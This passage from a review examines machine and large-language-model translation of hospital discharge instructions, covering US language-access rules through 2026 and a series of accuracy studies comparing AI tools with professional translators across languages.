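The review requirement stayed in effect through several changes to related policy in 2025 and 2026. Youdelman and de Kervor explain that the 2025 executive order making English the official language applies only to federal agencies and does not change hospitals' duties. A federal court later struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but those parts concerned gender identity, according to IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026).

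On July 23, 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, meaning liability for practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge, an association of organizations that serve older people, notes in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) that the change affects only Title VI. The MT provision belongs to the Section 1557 rule and was still in the official text on July 20. These documents confirm its status only up to late July, so a hospital should check for later amendments. Enforcement is also uncertain because in May HHS announced a restructuring of its civil rights office.

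### Consent before the 2024 rule

Mehandru and colleagues say that clinicians were not legally required to call an interpreter when asking for consent. This is misleading, even for 2022. The 2020 rule already required language assistance to be free, accurate and timely whenever a hospital had to provide it, according to the explanation on GovInfo. It used a four-factor test to decide what a hospital had to provide. Supporters valued the test's flexibility for organizations with limited resources, while critics found it vague.

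The remark may be narrowly correct, since the rule did not require an interpreter for every consent conversation. But explaining surgery to a patient who does not understand English is one of the clearest cases in which a hospital would have owed language assistance. The 2024 rule drops the four-factor test and requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter whenever the law calls for interpretation, though the patient can still refuse one.

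Clinicians' legal risk does not mainly concern consent. Youdelman and de Kervor cite a study of 35 malpractice and negligence cases from 2005 to 2009 that involved significant language barriers. The providers had not used competent interpreters in 32 of them, and the cases cost more than $5 million in total.

### Human review or a better-equipped clinician

The federal rule requires review by someone who can read both languages. Mehandru and colleagues leave the decision with the clinician and try to help with warnings, approved phrases and teach-back. For written instructions, human review is safer, because a translator can catch a translation that says "keep taking" when the doctor meant "stop taking." Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* recommends that another translator or other reviewers check translated material a second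 time.

The main disadvantages are delay and cost. Medicare and most private insurers do not pay for language services. Giving the patient only an English page is not a good solution either, because the rule requires help to be timely as well as accurate. A hospital could have an interpreter explain the instructions at discharge and send the reviewed translation later.

Human review also cannot show whether the patient understood. Even a perfect translation does not help someone who cannot read it, so hospitals still need teach-back and audio. Approved phrases could make review faster too. In the invented example, the translator would mainly need to check the sentence about the notebook and the drug's name. The rule does not explain how it applies to a page that mixes human and machine translation, so hospitals would need guidance from HHS.

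### Hospital trials in 2026

Some hospitals are already trying AI translation with patients. Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is developing and evaluating a tool with Heidi, a medical AI company (Lagonsin, 2026, *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*). About 45% of Monash's patients speak a language other than English at home. The tool translates conversations in real time and will initially cover 10 languages. Professional interpreters will continue to work with patients, especially in complex or sensitive conversations.

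This is close to how the clinicians in the 2022 interviews divided the work, except that Monash is using software designed for hospitals. The health service hopes to reduce misunderstandings and improve safety, but Lagonsin does not mention randomization, a comparison group or any measure of patients' health. The researchers may be collecting such data, and other hospitals may be running stronger trials. To meet Mehandru and colleagues' standard, Monash would need to compare outcomes such as medication errors or readmissions between patients who had the tool and similar patients who did not.

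## Later tests of physicians' judgment and of translation accuracy

In 2023 Salehi's group (Mehandru and colleagues) ran a randomized experiment to test whether software could help physicians who read no Chinese decide which Chinese translations to give a patient. A year earlier the group had called for a trial that measured patients' health, but this experiment measured physicians' decisions.

The researchers took 28 sentences from six emergency discharge instructions written at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and ran them through Google Translate. They chose some sentences because the English was complex or had words with several meanings, so errors were more common than in an ordinary note.

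Three physicians who knew both English and Chinese determined the correct answers. Each independently judged whether the Chinese conveyed the meaning of the English and rated the clinical risk on five levels, from insignificant to life-threatening. They then met with Mehandru to settle disagreements about risk. Of the 28 translations, 15 counted as adequate and 13 as inadequate, and nine carried at least a moderate risk.

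The 65 physicians saw 28 English sentences, each with its Chinese translation. For each one, they said whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They first did this without help, then judged the same sentences again with one of two randomly assigned aids.

Thirty physicians saw a quality estimation (QE) label. The QE model gives each translation a number between −1 and 1, which is hard to interpret, so the team converted it into one of three labels, for translations that were "consistent" with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, which Google Translate made by translating its own Chinese output back into English.

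### Counting confidence as well as accuracy

A decision was correct if the physician gave out an adequate translation or held back an inadequate one. The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one:

CWA = (1/*S*) × the sum of (*d* × *c*/5) over all sentences

Here *S* is the number of sentences, *c* is the physician's confidence in each decision, and *d* is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one.

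Suppose a physician judges three sentences correctly, with confidence 5, 3 and 2, and one wrongly, with confidence 4. The score is (5 + 3 + 2 − 4) / 20 = 0.30, or 30 on the hundred-point scale that the reported results appear to use. If the physician's confidence in the wrong answer were only 1, the score would be 45, with the same number of correct answers.

QE labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. In the back-translation group, the average changed little, from 7.9 to 8.6. The difference between the two aided groups was statistically significant. All these scores are low. A physician who handed out every translation with full confidence would have scored about 7, because 15 of the 28 were adequate.

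The results differ greatly for the dangerous sentences. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly on the seven sample sentences from Mehandru and colleagues.

| What the sentence tells the patient | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
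| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

### Why each aid won on a different measure

The overall score counts every sentence equally, so withholding a harmless translation lowers it as much as handing out a dangerous one. Physicians with QE labels did better than those with back-translations on adequate translations but worse on inadequate ones.

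Back-translation seems to have made physicians suspicious of translations in general. In one example, the back-translation of a sentence telling patients why they *were* in the hospital was in the present tense. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the Chinese translation may have been correct, and the QE model labeled it consistent.

QE failed on the dangerous sentences because the labels were often wrong. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the model rated two as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label. Both high-risk translations, including the antibiotic instruction, got the middle label. A doctor couldn't tell from that label whether the missing part was the dose. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, and 80% of the QE group rejected it.

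These findings partly restore the case for back-translation, which had raised users' trust without improving translations in an earlier experiment on booking hotel rooms. The physicians reported little trust in either system afterward. Those who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at an average of 1.6 out of 5, while the other group gave the QE system 2.6. The researchers suggest combining the two aids, but no physician in the experiment saw both at once.

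Physicians always judged the sentences unaided first and then judged the same sentences with an aid, so some of the improvement with quality estimation could come from seeing them twice. But the back-translation group also saw them twice and barely improved, and the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on the first round.

The choice of sentences matters more, because nearly half of the translations were inadequate, compared with about a fifth of the Chinese sentences in the 2019 study by Khoong's team. Most translated sentences in an ordinary note are adequate, so doctors who relied on back-translation would probably reject more good translations for each bad one they caught.

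The researchers also gave the physicians unusual instructions, telling them to ignore lawsuits and regulations and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the text with the patient. The physicians could only answer yes or no, whereas in practice a doctor could reword the sentence. The experiment covered one language pair and one translation system and involved no patients, so it can't show whether either aid prevents harm.

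### Spanish is close to professional quality

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural MT system, with a professional translation vendor on 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families. The accuracy studies available in 2022 had not given the same text to human translators.

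Professional translators then scored the results in 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, without knowing which version they were reading. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. The table shows how many sections and how many whole instructions contained at least one such error.

| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, software | Whole instructions, professional |
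|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the software matched the professionals section by section, although its wording was less fluent. The gap for whole instructions, eight versus four out of 34, could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference.

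Surprisingly, more than half of the instructions that professionals translated into Chinese contained an error that might delay care or cause more serious harm, so a hospital can't assume that a professional translation is free of such errors.

Other studies support the result for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real free-text notes by emergency doctors. Two physicians and two certified medical interpreters gave the translations average scores between 4.8 and 5 out of 5. One reviewer marked down a single note over the word for "concussion", which turned out to be an acceptable regional variant. Although none of the 100 translations was unacceptable, the true rate of unacceptable translations could plausibly be as high as about 3%, and the reviewers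 had no human translations for comparison.

*Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on personalized instructions. GPT-4o performed about as well as professional translators, according to a review of the field by Briva-Iglesias (2026), *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*.

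Elaine Khoong, whose 2019 study led her to cautiously support Google Translate, later helped compare it with ChatGPT-4. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested both tools on patient-specific emergency discharge instructions in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese but did worse in Russian. The researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less.

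In UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS*, Khoong recommends considering machine translation for low-risk written communication from English to Spanish. She compares it with what patients would otherwise get, often a page in English. She cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language.

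### Results diverge in other languages

The two 2025 studies seem to contradict each other on Chinese translation. Kong and colleagues found at least 90% of sentences accurate, while Martos and colleagues found a clinically impactful error in about half of the sections.

Part of the gap arises because a section has more chances for error than a single sentence. If each sentence has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a four-sentence section has only a 66% chance of being entirely right. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in software, texts and judges. The professionals' 20% error rate in Chinese suggests that the Seattle judges were strict.

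Results for Vietnamese also conflict. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Vietnamese, Albanian and Brazilian Portuguese. One professional medical translator per language scored the output. The Vietnamese translator found nothing potentially harmful, but Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in two of the four Albanian instructions and one of the four Portuguese ones, often by mishandling abbreviations.

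ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful errors in any of the three languages, but it translated only four short instructions into each. Finding no harmful errors in 12 translations is compatible with a true harmful-error rate above one in five. The three tools' average scores were close, at 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5. Within individual languages, the only significant difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored higher than Google Translate.

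The Seattle hospital also tried adapting general software to medicine, an approach close to what the 2022 paper recommended. It gave the Azure system its own professionally translated patient documents, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Bilingual staff who compared samples preferred the adapted version only in Vietnamese, and the vendor did not offer the option for Somali, where the software most needed improvement. The staff compared only two instructions per language, which is too few to justify giving up on adapted systems, but the result is a reason to test them.

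### Why rewording fails when the software lacks the word

Mehandru returned to low-resource languages in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google Translate in Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Native speakers judged 500 translated sentences in each language, and a physician who speaks both checked their labels. Half of the sentences came from public health information and half from the discharge records of a Boston hospital.

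Across the two languages, 46.6% of the discharge translations were inadequate, compared with 38.5% of the public health ones. The team selected sentences to capture a wide range of errors, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in an ordinary note. But the difference suggests that testing a tool on public health material may overstate its accuracy on discharge notes.

The software consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, so one patient would have read that they were going home with insecticide to take by mouth. An Amharic translation turned a plan to "wean down" a medicine into a plan to cut off breasts. Another dropped the "non" from "non-weight bearing", making it an instruction to put weight on a limb that needed rest.

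Nigatu and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the translation software unchanged. In one, a large language model rewrote the English more plainly, much as the clinicians in the 2022 interviews did by hand. In the other, Google Translate translated the English into Arabic first and then into the target language. They chose Arabic because it is related to both target languages and has far more text online than either.

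Each remedy fixed some ambiguous sentences. In the discharge material, rewording cut high-risk errors by 3.6 percentage points in Amharic, and translating through Arabic cut them by 6.8 points in Tigrinya. But neither remedy helped when the software lacked a medical word, so "antibiotics" was still translated as "insecticide". Rewording also introduced mistakes, such as changing "stump" to the remaining part of a hand when the original named no limb.

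### Having a professional correct the draft

US rules require a qualified translator to review machine translations of critical text. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a review works by comparing three translations of 20 passages from a children's hospital. ChatGPT-4o produced one, a professional wrote another from scratch, and a different professional corrected the ChatGPT version (post-editing).

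The languages were Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the versions without knowing their source.

ChatGPT-4o alone was about as good as the professionals in Spanish and Bengali, although researchers usually count Bengali as a low-resource language. It did worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations and 3.9 for the post-edited ones. Across all languages, raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the purely human one 28.4% of the time.

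Post-editing was also faster, averaging 7.1 minutes per passage compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. In Armenian, the draft needed so much correction that editing took 11.2 minutes, only slightly less than the 13 minutes needed to translate from scratch.

The Somali results are more worrying. Editors spent only 3.9 minutes on drafts that were among the weakest, and linguists rated the edited translations below the professional version for completeness and fluency. The editors may have left too many errors uncorrected, which is a known risk when people review machine output.

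The timings also leave out administrative steps and the wait in a translator's queue. Brewster and colleagues note that hospital translations often take several days, so a hospital would also have to shorten the queue before a patient could leave with the corrected page. The raters scored quality but didn't count harmful errors, so the study doesn't show how many dangerous mistakes a reviewer misses.

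Briva-Iglesias points out that translation researchers already knew post-editing could save time without lowering quality, and thinks medical researchers overlooked that research. He also objects to calling the translator a "human in the loop", which he finds dehumanizing.

### Are newer models closing the gap?

Each of these error rates applies only to the system tested. Wu's team used the public tools available in September 2024, and Brewster's team used a November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o. Developers have released newer models since then.

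Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in these studies in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages, then translate the results back into English. Another program scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the meaning of each English back-translation matched the original.

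The models averaged between 0.92 and 0.99. The two low-resource languages, Tagalog and Haitian Creole, averaged 0.952, and the high-resource languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, averaged 0.948, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, especially for Haitian Creole, because an earlier study had found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

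The scores don't measure safety, however, because no human judged the translations. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such a program may miss a wrong dose or a lost "not", the kind of error that Google Translate made in Amharic. In the 2023 experiment, an automated score passed two of nine harmful translations.

Professional translations of the same leaflets scored 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back, about the same as the two weakest models' own translations. A literal translation is easier to turn back into the original English than a freer one that may read better to a patient, so these scores probably don't mean that the professionals were worse.

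Leaflets are also easier to translate than discharge notes. Editors have already polished the English, and the models may have seen the published translations in training. When the team shuffled the sentences to test for memorization, most results held, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%. The researchers conclude that their data don't justify relaxing human review of critical documents, and they call for bilingual clinicians to check a random sample of the translations.
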